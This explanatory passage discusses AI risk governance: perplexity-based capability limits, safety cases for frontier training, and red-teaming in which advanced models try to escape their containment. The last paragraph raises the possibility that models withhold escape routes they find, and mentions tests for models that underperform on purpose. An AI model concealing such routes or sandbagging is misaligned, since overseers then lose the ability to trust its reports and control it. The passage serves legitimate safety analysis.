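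A capability limit needs a good measure of ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A capability limit can therefore be as hard to audit as a vague scenario, and it also restricts systems that would have been harmless.

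Another approach makes the developer argue that a system is safe, instead of waiting for somebody to argue that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing an important kind of training on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. But a safety case usually lists the ways something could go wrong and shows that each is under control, so it can miss dangers that nobody thought to list. Stanford found the same weakness in scientific reasoning.

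OpenAI has tried to extend its own list of dangers with help from its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. These models may well find escape routes that no person would think of, but they may also withhold some. OpenAI's tests for models that underperform on purpose are still in a Research Category.
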